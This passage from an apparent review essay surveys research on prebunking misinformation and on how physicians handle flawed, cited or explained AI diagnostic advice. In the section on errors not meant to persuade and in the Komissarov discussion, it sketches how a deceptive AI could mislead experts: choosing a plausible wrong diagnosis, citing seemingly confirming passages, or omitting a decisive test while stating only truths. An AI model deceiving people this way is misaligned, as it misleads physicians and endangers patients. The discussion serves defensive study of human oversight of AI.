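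Roozenbeek and colleagues also showed two of the videos as YouTube ads, which nearly a million people watched. Within a day, some viewers answered one question about which technique a headline used. They were right slightly more often than similar users who had not seen the video, and the reported effect implies a gain of at most about 4.5 percentage points. All six headlines used a technique, so the test couldn't measure whether viewers had also started to see tricks in honest headlines.

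### The dispute over discernment

Many other tests have the same limitation. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* combines 40 studies with 85,373 participants, but its two main outcomes are how credible people find misleading content and how likely they are to share it. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) compares *Bad News* with Tetris and reports results for 18 fake headlines. Participants also rated three true headlines, but the paper doesn't mention them.

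Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalyzed data from five papers on *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, including the ratings of those three true headlines. People had rated each headline from 1 to 7, so the researchers could calculate the acceptance rates for true headlines (H) and false headlines (F) at several thresholds. For example, they could count ratings of 4 or more as acceptance, then only ratings of 5 or more. Plotting H against F at each threshold gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

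The area under this curve measures discernment. It equals the probability that someone will rate a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discernment. Unlike d', this measure does not assume that the ratings follow two bell curves of the same width. For response bias, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham used a score from −1 to 1, on which higher values mean that people reject more of everything. Some of their results were:

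| Game | People | Discernment before | Discernment after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, online players | 13,564 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, randomised trial | 96 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Tetris, same trial | 102 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| *Go Viral!*, online players | 1,771 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

People became more inclined to reject headlines after playing *Bad News* or *Go Viral!*, but their discernment hardly changed. Across all the data, discernment rose by 0.17 standard deviations after the inoculation games and by 0.09 in the comparison groups, which played Tetris or nothing, but the difference was not significant. Bias toward rejecting headlines rose by 0.57 standard deviations after the games and by 0.16 in the comparison groups, a significant difference.

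The 13,564 online players did improve a little, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham think the choice of headlines explains this. Both true headlines were about famous events, Donald Trump's plan for a border wall and Britain's exit from the European Union. Players already rated them 6.1 out of 7 on average before the game. The false ones were less obvious, such as a claim that a pay dispute would delay the last season of *Game of Thrones*. Someone who became suspicious of all news would still believe in Brexit but might start to doubt the *Game of Thrones* story, which would look like better discernment.

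In the randomised trial, the true headlines were about as obscure as the false ones. One reported that television ratings for the Super Bowl had hit a ten-year low. *Bad News* lowered participants' ratings of both true and false headlines and did not detectably improve their ability to tell the two apart.

This is good evidence that the games can make people more suspicious, but the title's claim that they do not improve discernment is too strong. The estimated benefit over the comparison groups was 0.08 standard deviations, and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.22 to 0.38, so the games could have had a useful effect. Some of the trials had fewer than 60 people per group and only three true headlines, too few to measure discernment well.

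By contrast, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that inoculation improved discernment without making people more suspicious in general.

Both teams used signal detection theory to separate discernment from bias, so that choice doesn't explain their disagreement. Simchon and colleagues had many more experiments, including tests of videos as well as games. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham calculated a discernment score for each person and compared the average changes, whereas Simchon and colleagues fitted one model to all the data, estimating the effect in each experiment and the overall effect together. With more data, such a model can detect a small improvement that separate trials would miss.

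The two analyses may also differ in what counts as a correct answer. The games were tested mostly on true and false headlines, whereas Roozenbeek and colleagues tested their videos on posts with and without a manipulative technique. If many of the 33 experiments used the second kind of test, part of the gain may come from people getting better at recognizing techniques rather than at judging what is true.

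Stafford points out that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group, several of whose members developed the treatments. If the experiments shared a flaw, such as test items with unrealistically clear signs of manipulation, combining their results would not remove it. Stafford also mentions an independent study by Hoes and colleagues, the experiment in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong described earlier, which found more scepticism but no better discernment. Because it tested fact-checks, tips and news stories, it is only indirect evidence about inoculation games and videos.

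Based on the larger analysis, inoculation probably improves discernment somewhat on test items like the ones these researchers use. It is less clear whether it also helps people judge ordinary claims, which may be false without using any of the techniques.

### Recognising a technique and judging the truth

Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in five studies with 7,286 people, reported in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*. Yao cites these experiments. The researchers based their headlines on real examples of true and false news, and varied whether each headline used emotional manipulation. A video about emotional manipulation helped people recognise it but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

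An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of all arguments, whether they are sound or false. After learning to recognise emotional language, the judge accepts only 50% of the arguments that use it and still accepts 70% of the rest. What happens next depends on how common emotional language is:

| Sound arguments with emotional language | False arguments with emotional language | Sound arguments accepted | False arguments accepted |
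|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 66% | 58% |
| 40% | 40% | 62% | 62% |
| 20% | 0% | 66% | 70% |

The lesson improves discernment only if false arguments use the technique more often than sound ones. If both use it equally, the judge rejects more of both. Pennycook and colleagues varied emotional manipulation in both true and false headlines, so emotional manipulation may have been a poor guide to the truth in their experiments. The video might help more where emotional language is a sign of false news.

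Combining the video with an accuracy prompt did improve truth discernment, because people believed more of the true headlines. The prompt may have reminded them that an emotional headline can still be true, although this result alone doesn't establish that. A lesson about a technique should therefore probably include practice in judging whether claims are true, with examples of true claims that use the technique.

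Lessons about logical fallacies also vary in how well they work. Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, showed 1,603 people either an unrelated video or a video about one of three fallacies: whataboutism (answering an accusation by accusing someone else), the straw man (attacking a distorted version of an opponent's argument) or moving the goalposts (demanding different evidence once someone has met the original demand).

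All three videos helped people detect the fallacy they covered, but only the straw man video made people better at telling fallacious posts from others. The video about moving the goalposts seemed to make people distrust relevant posts whether or not they contained the fallacy. This could be because moving the goalposts resembles reasonable caution, such as when a reviewer asks for another test after seeing a surprising result.

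In a companion experiment with 1,583 people in Britain, separate videos about polarisation, conspiracy theories and fake experts all helped people detect manipulative posts, but only the polarisation video clearly improved discernment. A trainer can't assume that a video will improve discernment just because a similar one did.

Inoculation doesn't always make people reject true claims. In an exploratory analysis from *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation focused on accuracy made people slightly better at judging false statements that argued for delaying climate action, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It made no meaningful difference to how they judged true statements, or false statements in favour of climate action.

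### Inoculation by chatbot

A chatbot can adapt the refutation to each person's beliefs and ask them to take part. Szabó and colleagues built MindFort, in which a GPT-4o chatbot named Forty first argues for a misconception. When one participant replied that the effect of brushing depends on the toothpaste, Forty asked how they could find out which toothpastes are abrasive. The participant found that some whitening toothpastes contain ingredients that could damage enamel. Forty praised the research and added that regular brushing is still important.

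The researchers recruited 65 people and analysed the results of 61. Each person had four lessons, on exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene and protecting nature. For one topic they talked to Forty, for another they wrote their own refutations of four misconceptions, and for a third they read an essay supporting the true belief. They had no preparation for the fourth. After each lesson they read a persuasive article with misused citations that argued against the true belief, then rated how certain they were of that belief on a 15-point scale.

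The article lowered certainty by 2.2 points without preparation, 1.8 after the supportive essay, 1.6 after the writing exercise and 0.5 after the conversation with Forty. The drop after Forty was significantly smaller than the drop without preparation, but not significantly smaller than the drop after the essay or the writing exercise.

Szabó and colleagues also report that Forty did significantly better than reading or writing after they accounted for how persuadable each person was. To do this, they subtracted each person's score without preparation from that person's score with each treatment. Subtracting the same number from all of a person's scores can't change the difference between two treatments for that person, so the significant result must have come from something else in the analysis, probably the removal of outliers.

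Other results from the experiment are less favourable to the chatbot. No treatment had a significant benefit in a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and topics, and the estimate was slightly better for the supportive essay than for Forty. People also lost less certainty over the lesson with the essay (0.5 points) than with Forty (1.4 points). The experiment shows that people can do an inoculation exercise with a chatbot, but gives little reason to prefer a chatbot to an essay.

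*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written inoculation in a much larger experiment, which recruited 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 American presidential election. About nine in ten used a chatbot, and the rest read an article. Both contained the same material, which GPT-4o had written with guidance from the researchers.

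The chatbot followed a script. It introduced a rumour, such as the claim that thousands of dead people were on the voter rolls, and gave facts and arguments against it. It then asked for the person's reaction, answered questions and moved on to the next rumour. People in the control group received AI-written material on other subjects, such as how to plan for voting. Afterwards, everyone read two real articles that promoted the rumours.

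People then rated their agreement with the rumours from 0 to 10. Before the experiment, the average was about 4.7. Agreement rose by 0.19 points in the control group and fell by 0.13 in the inoculated group, a difference of 0.32. When the researchers questioned 4,385 of the same people again after the election, the difference was 0.20 points and still significant. These effects are small, but the experiment took place during a campaign, when people were hearing many other claims about the election.

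Inoculation also raised confidence in the national vote count by 0.16 points, but this effect was no longer detectable after the election. By then, confidence depended much more on who had won. Republicans' confidence rose by about a point relative to other voters', several times the effect of the treatment.

Articles and chatbots reduced belief in the rumours by similar amounts, although the article group was small, so the study could have missed a modest difference. A chatbot may therefore not be worth the extra cost if an article can present the same facts. Many participants had already heard and believed such rumours. Republicans rated their belief at about 7 out of 10 at the start, so for them the treatment was partly a correction rather than an inoculation.

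Belief in other rumours on the topic, which the treatment had not covered, also fell, by 0.48 points at first and 0.44 after the election. Linegar and colleagues see this as a sign of broader resistance to misinformation. It could also mean that people had become more inclined to dismiss any report of election problems. All the rumours were false, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Including some true reports, such as one about a county that sent voters the wrong ballots, would have helped.

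### Inoculation against AI arguments

In both chatbot experiments, AI delivered the inoculation, but participants then read misleading articles, not arguments from an AI system they had consulted. The results therefore don't show how well inoculated people would resist a chatbot that could answer their objections or change its argument.

Very little research directly tests inoculation before people encounter deceptive AI arguments. In the AI Watchdog experiment, lessons given before the conversation did not significantly reduce how often people followed the chatbot's steering. Orchinik and Rand's warning that chatbots can be told to persuade people reduced persuasion. The warning resembles the threat part of inoculation because it alerted people to an attack without refuting any argument.

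Komissarov proposes using inoculation theory to teach people about AI. Besides hearing that AI makes mistakes, students would use it for real tasks, experience some of its failures, and learn when to accept an answer, when to check it and when to ask an expert. Komissarov expects them to move from enthusiasm through disappointment to more selective trust.

The evidence so far comes mainly from observations in teaching, including two students' stories from a 57-student programming course. One student let an AI design an entire application, which failed during a live demonstration. Afterwards, this student used AI for individual functions but designed the structure and wrote the tests personally. The other student saw an AI praise a statistical analysis that contained a basic error, which a fellow student spotted at once. From then on, the second student always asked the AI what was wrong with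 the work before asking whether it was good.

These are sensible habits, but Komissarov acknowledges that the course had no control group and no validated measure of how well students judged AI output. The students might have learned the same lessons from experience with any unreliable tool. Asking an AI what is wrong with an answer could also fail if the AI is deceptive, because it could offer minor criticisms and leave out the serious one.

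Komissarov's theoretical argument also has a weakness. It treats telling students about AI errors as a supportive defence, which McGuire found to be weaker than refutation. But a supportive defence gives people reasons for something they already believe, while a warning about AI errors is closer to the threat part of inoculation, so McGuire's comparison doesn't show that such warnings are ineffective. Students who discover an AI's mistake and then learn the right answer are also getting feedback. Jones and colleagues found that feedback made people much more selective about which chatbot to rely on, and inoculation theory isn't needed to explain that.

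Komissarov suggests randomly assigning students to experience-based lessons, ordinary instruction or no lessons, and later measuring their decisions when they use AI. For this to test discernment, some of the AI's answers would have to be right and others wrong. The test should also include kinds of error the lessons did not cover, to see whether the training helps with them.

### When the fault is a false technical premise

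Even if technique training works against AI arguments, it may not help much with technical ones, because it can help people notice a doubtful premise but not judge whether the premise is true. Suppose an AI argues that a crack in a steel beam came from either corrosion or metal fatigue, that tests rule out corrosion, and that the cause must therefore be fatigue. An engineer who has watched the video about false dichotomies might ask whether there could be another cause, such as a faulty weld. If there couldn't be, the argument is sound, and the engineer needs to know about steel to tell.

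In the earlier bridge example, the training would not even do that. The false claim about wind in step 43 didn't involve a dichotomy, emotional language or an attack on anyone, so an engineer trained to look for such techniques would have no reason to stop there, and might even feel reassured by not finding any. If some sound arguments used the techniques, the engineer could reject those while accepting as many false arguments as before, as in the last row of the table about emotional language.

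Inoculation against specific errors may be more useful here. If AI systems often took wind data from an outdated source, a short text could warn engineers, show a plausible example and explain how to check the data. Engineers could then find an error that a general lesson on persuasion would not reveal. But someone would first have to discover that AI systems make this mistake, and the text would not help with a false premise that nobody had anticipated.

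## Training and confidence signals tested on physicians

Spotting a false technical premise takes knowledge of the subject. Physicians reviewing an AI's diagnosis often have that knowledge, and the best measurements of how experts use their knowledge come from medicine. In some experiments, the physicians had also studied how AI makes mistakes, or saw a signal of how much to trust each answer.

### Training in AI literacy

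In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. For each case, they could choose to read a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, and could use their ordinary reference sources.

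Half of the physicians received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from then graded the reasoning, including the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

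| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points in reasoning scores and 18.3 points in first-choice diagnoses. These figures are averages over all six cases, three of which contained errors. If the errors did harm only in those three, the adjusted loss in reasoning scores there was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Physicians who never opened a flawed recommendation couldn't be misled by it, so the loss may have been larger among those who read one.

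Every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training were not enough to protect them. It doesn't show whether the training helped, because flawed advice might have hurt untrained physicians' performance just as much or much more. Measuring the effect of the course would take four groups: trained and untrained physicians, each given either error-free or flawed advice.

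Even then, a smaller gap wouldn't prove that the course had worked, since physicians who ignored ChatGPT would show no gap. Ignoring it could make their diagnoses worse. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial in Pakistan, 58 physicians who had also had AI training diagnosed similar written cases. Those with a language model scored 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those with only conventional resources.

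The two trials may not have used equally hard cases. Qazi and colleagues compared flawed advice with perfect advice rather than with no advice, and their averages imply a score of roughly 60% on the flawed cases. Even a recommendation with a serious error can list the right tests or mention a diagnosis the physician hadn't thought of.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a shorter lesson, a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they seem to have noticed that it had changed their minds without knowing whether their answers had improved. Again, every student received the lecture, so its effect is unknown.

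Experience in the medical subject itself has a clearer benefit. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%, while that of very experienced radiologists dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

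### A traffic light for each recommendation

General training doesn't identify which recommendations are wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), from the same group, tested a defence meant to do so. In the study, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

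One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind them that it makes mistakes, and a confidence signal for each case, shown as a number and a coloured light. Under the plan that Lahore University of Management Sciences registered for the trial, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and software averages the three ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green at 100%.

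Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. The rule would then work like this:

| Ratings by the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 65%, 70% | 65% | Red |
| 85%, 90%, 95% | 90% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 45% | 82% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

Green requires complete certainty from all three models, so most good advice would probably get an orange light. Averaging can also hide disagreement. In the third row, one model rates the recommendation as more likely wrong than right, but the light is the same as for advice that all three rate as probably good. Showing the lowest rating as well would reveal the disagreement.

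Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 points higher than those without (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the benefit came on top of AI training. However, the result doesn't show whether the reminder or the light was responsible, and the true effect could be very small.

The 7.6 points also average the cases with flawed advice and the cases with correct advice. For a defence against bad arguments this matters a great deal, since very different results would produce the same average. Here are three possibilities, with the average change to expect if only one recommendation in 20 were flawed:

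| Change with flawed advice | Change with correct advice | Average in the trial | Average if 5% of advice is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| +15.2 | 0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| +20.2 | −5.0 | +7.6 | −3.7 |

In the first case, the signals make physicians better at using all advice, perhaps because an orange or green light reassures them when the AI is right. In the last case, red or orange lights discourage physicians from following some good recommendations, and the defence would lower scores in a clinic where the AI rarely makes errors. The scores also don't directly measure whether physicians accepted or rejected the advice, because a physician could adopt the wrong diagnosis and still earn credit for listing sensible tests.

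The result also depends on how well the three models spotted the errors. The researchers had planted these errors in ChatGPT's text, so GPT-5.1 may have spotted them more easily than it would spot its own mistakes.

A light for the whole recommendation suits a short case, which a physician can reread in a minute. It could also help with long arguments, even though it doesn't show where the error is. In the bridge example, one argument in 20 was unsound. If a red light appeared on 80% of the unsound arguments and 10% of the sound ones, it would raise the chance that an argument was unsound from 5% to about 30%. The engineer should then do a full check if avoiding an error was worth more than about 34 hours of work, compared with 200 hours if there were no warning system. If the system was in use and no red light appeared, the threshold would rise to about 865 hours.

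### Citations that seem to support the answer

Physicians can also look for a signal of reliability in the evidence that comes with an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. They answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches a guideline collection and a textbook and has a language model answer from what it finds. The physicians judged whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer, and could then revise their own.

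Across the 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the improvement may have come simply from considering the question twice.

When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, the physician adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician held firm 64.6% of the time. These rates give a d' of 0.74, with almost no lean towards accepting or rejecting. But they conceal a large difference between decisions in which the physician thought at least one citation supported the answer and decisions in which no citation seemed to:

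| | Some citation seemed supportive | None seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's correct answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Kept own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |
| Discernment (d') | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.56 | 0.91 |

Physicians who saw support for CORA's answer leaned towards accepting it, and those who saw none leaned heavily towards rejecting it. This policy was unreliable because apparent support was only a weak sign that an answer was right. In these disagreements, physicians saw support for 71% of CORA's correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones.

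A cited passage can cover the right disease and drug without answering the question. It might confirm that a drug treats a rash, for example, when the question is whether a pregnant patient can take it. Chanda and colleagues suggest that such a citation may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look checked. In the Google DeepMind experiment on checking sentences, quotations did no detectable harm when people saw them without the system's verdict. CORA's citations always came with its answer, which may have encouraged physicians to read them as confirmation.

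The evidence for harm is thin, though. It rests on 48 decisions, and the citations seemed supportive in only 23 of them. The physicians also rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so a physician already half persuaded by a wrong answer might have read a vague passage as supportive. In that case, persuasion would have caused the apparent support, rather than the other way around. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign good, merely relevant and contradictory citations to both right and wrong answers, as Chanda and colleagues propose.

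Physicians in this experiment missed more correct answers by distrusting CORA than by trusting it. They rejected CORA's correct answer 61 times when their own was wrong, and gave up a correct answer for CORA's wrong one 17 times. The counts imply that CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, so always following it would have produced a higher score than the 82.6% physicians achieved.

### Step-by-step explanations in radiology

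Explanations seem to have done much better in a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. Some worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short comment on each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

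Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis, and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the AI's errors.

The rates at which radiologists followed the AI only partly support this. Spitzer and colleagues report them according to whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct:

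| GPT-4's output | Plain diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Correct diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | – |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

(For the list, these figures refer to the diagnosis in first place. No wrong diagnosis came with correct step-by-step reasoning.)

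Step-by-step reasoning was far safer than the list when the AI was wrong, but no safer than the plain diagnosis. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning behind them was wrong as when it was right. They may have recognised the right diagnosis from their own knowledge and paid little attention to the steps.

Much of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the plain diagnosis came from correct advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it didn't, and radiologists followed its correct diagnoses more often when they saw the reasoning. Together, these differences account for at least five of the 7.2 points. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant benefit from step-by-step reasoning in cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three forms. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness did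 find a significant benefit, with about 1.7 times the odds of a correct diagnosis. The format may therefore have helped beyond GPT-4's higher accuracy, but mainly by making correct advice more convincing.

The poor result for the list is surprising, since doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one. In one case, a woman had a mass in an eye that had been blind for years, and signs of cancer in her liver and bones. The step-by-step output correctly named a melanoma that had started in the eye. The list put metastatic carcinoma first of five diagnoses and left out melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop considering what it might be missing.

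### Why explanations help in some experiments and hurt in others

The dermatology and radiology results conflict less than their titles and conclusions suggest. In both studies, accuracy rose by about 12 points, and the AI was usually right and more accurate than the physicians it advised. Anything that led physicians to accept more of its answers would therefore tend to raise average accuracy, even if they became no better at rejecting the wrong ones. Qazi and colleagues' trial with ChatGPT-4o compared flawed advice with perfect advice, so it could show only harm.

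The evidence physicians had to assess also differed. Step-by-step reasoning about a scan refers to symptoms and images that the radiologist can see. A textbook passage makes a general statement, and the physician has to decide whether it settles the particular question. Checking the reasoning may have been easier than checking the citations, but nobody compared the two on the same cases.

Expertise probably matters as well. In Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, 623 members of the public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. When the AI gave only a prediction, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points if the prediction was right and fell by 14.6 if it was wrong. Adding a language model's explanation increased both effects, to a gain of 13.4 points and a loss of 21.1.

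The 153 primary care physicians in the same study had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, with or without explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports Xu's interpretation that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while other people treat it as part of the evidence.

Experience may have protected the physicians, but they may also have been less resilient than they looked. Working alone, they ranked the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, so there were few correct answers for the AI to lead them away from. A physician who dropped one wrong diagnosis for the AI's, which was also wrong, would have looked unaffected. Xu and colleagues found that medical students given the same task deferred to the AI more than the physicians did, which fits the idea that experience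 protects people. They also found signs that physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's explanation before making their own diagnosis, although the order made no difference to final accuracy.

Explanations do not reliably protect experts from a bad AI system. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians using a systematically biased AI were 61.7% accurate. With explanations added, they were 63.9% accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. As in the study of psychiatric emergencies, the bias may have been hard to see in any single case.

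### Errors that were not meant to persuade

No AI system in these experiments was trying to deceive the physicians. Qazi and colleagues planted errors that they thought a trained doctor should catch, and the wrong answers in the dermatology and radiology experiments were the models' own mistakes. A deceptive system could pick the wrong diagnosis that best fits the visible symptoms and cite a passage that seems to confirm it.

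In the radiology experiment, every wrong step-by-step diagnosis came with a wrong explanation, but a deceptive AI could also avoid that flaw. Suppose a patient's symptoms fit both a common infection and a rare cancer, and one blood test in a long record points to the cancer. The AI could argue for the infection using only true statements and leave out the test. A physician who checked every step against the record would find each one correct. To catch the deception, the physician would have to search the record for what the explanation omitted, or make a diagnosis from the record before reading the AI's.

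## How long the protection lasts

A physician who learns to make a diagnosis before reading the AI's may give up the habit during a busy month. Most of the experiments described so far measured effects within minutes of the intervention, so they couldn't detect this.

Protection can last as a belief, a skill or a habit. Suppose an AI claims that Biden never visited American troops in Poland, and a fact-check shows a reader that he did. A month later, the reader may still know about the visit (belief), be better at catching false premises on other subjects (skill), or look up such claims without a reminder (habit).

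To test whether a belief has lasted, researchers only have to ask the same question again. To test whether a skill has lasted, they need to have people judge new true and false items without help. A habit is harder to measure because asking people to check something reminds them to do it. Researchers would have to record what people do unprompted, and very few have done so.

Changed beliefs can last long after a conversation. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which talking to a chatbot durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 22%. The chatbot answered each person's reasons with facts. In follow-up work, the effect disappeared when the chatbot had to persuade people without counterevidence. AI-written prebunking of election rumours still had a small effect after the election.

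But correcting a belief helps mainly with that claim, and false beliefs can last too. The witnesses who answered a chatbot's misleading questions about a robbery still had their false memories a week later.

### How quickly inoculation wears off

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues followed the effects of a text, a game and a video in five experiments with 11,759 people (*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, 2025).

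In the text experiment, participants estimated what share of climate scientists have concluded that humans are causing climate change (the correct answer is 97%). Some read a text that described this consensus and prepared them for misinformation about it. Participants then read a misleading petition suggesting that scientists disagree, either straight away or weeks later. Among those who read the petition straight away, the average estimate rose from 85% to 92% for participants who had read the text and fell from 84% to 80% for those who had not.

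Other participants played *Bad News* and rated the reliability of misleading posts, or watched a 30-second video about emotional language and rated how manipulative various posts were. Some people also received a booster, a reminder or repeat of the lesson, after eight or nine days. The differences from the control groups, in standard deviations, were:

| Inoculation | Straight away | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
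|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | not significant | not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | – | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half of its effect in eight days, and the game lost more than two thirds in nine. The text mainly protected a belief about one fact, so the slower decline of its effect doesn't show that people gained a lasting skill. The game's results cover only misleading posts, so if such games mostly make people suspicious of everything, part of the lost effect was unjustified distrust.

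The video's effect seems to have lasted best, but the test used to measure it may have prolonged it. In this experiment, everyone rated posts from the same ten news stories just after the video and again 29 days later. In an earlier experiment, different people took the test at each time, and the video's effect was no longer significant after two weeks. Maertens and colleagues suggest that taking the test acts as a booster.

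The study also compared three booster videos. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 with a video that explained the technique again without the original's emotional music and warnings. It was 0.26 with a video that only warned people about manipulation and 0.25 with a repeat of the original, both hardly better than no booster.

Maertens and colleagues conclude that inoculation lasts about as long as people remember the lesson. People who did better on a quiz about the lesson also resisted misinformation better, and boosters that repeated the content improved memory without making people more motivated to resist. However, memory can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the original video improved quiz scores at least as much as the explanatory booster did, but it improved people's ability to tell manipulative posts from neutral ones much less.

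Many participants dropped out, including 60% of those in the main video experiment. Dropout was similar across groups, so it probably didn't create the effects, but the people who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

### Five months on Instagram

In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) report a much longer effect. They showed a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation to 375,597 British Instagram users aged 18 to 34. Between one and ten days later, they asked some users whether an invented headline used fearmongering or a false dilemma. 59.6% of viewers correctly chose fearmongering, compared with 38.2% of a control group. Five months later the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, so the gap had not shrunk.

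This is weak evidence of a lasting effect, because the two groups may have differed from the start. The researchers assigned users born in certain months to the control group, which is nearly as good as random assignment. But among the people the advertisement reached, they questioned only the roughly 12% who had watched at least half of it. These viewers may already have known more or cared more about manipulation. That difference would still be there five months later, when the effect of a 19-second video would probably have faded.

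Only 0.85% of viewers and 0.34% of the control group answered the question, which gave 403 answers from each group. The later test had 244 answers from viewers and 432 from the control group, probably from different people than in the first test. Instagram allowed only one question with two options, so the researchers couldn't test whether viewers had also begun to see manipulation in honest headlines. Google, whose Jigsaw unit helped design the campaign, paid for the study.

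Viewers were also about three times as likely as the control group to click on a link to learn more (0.31% against 0.11%), and the difference remained five months later. Unlike answering the quiz, clicking was something people did without being asked, so it is closer to a habit. But people who watch more of an advertisement may click on more links anyway.

### Accuracy without the AI

Rani and colleagues tested whether help from an AI left people with a lasting skill once the AI was removed. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news images with headlines were real or fake. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

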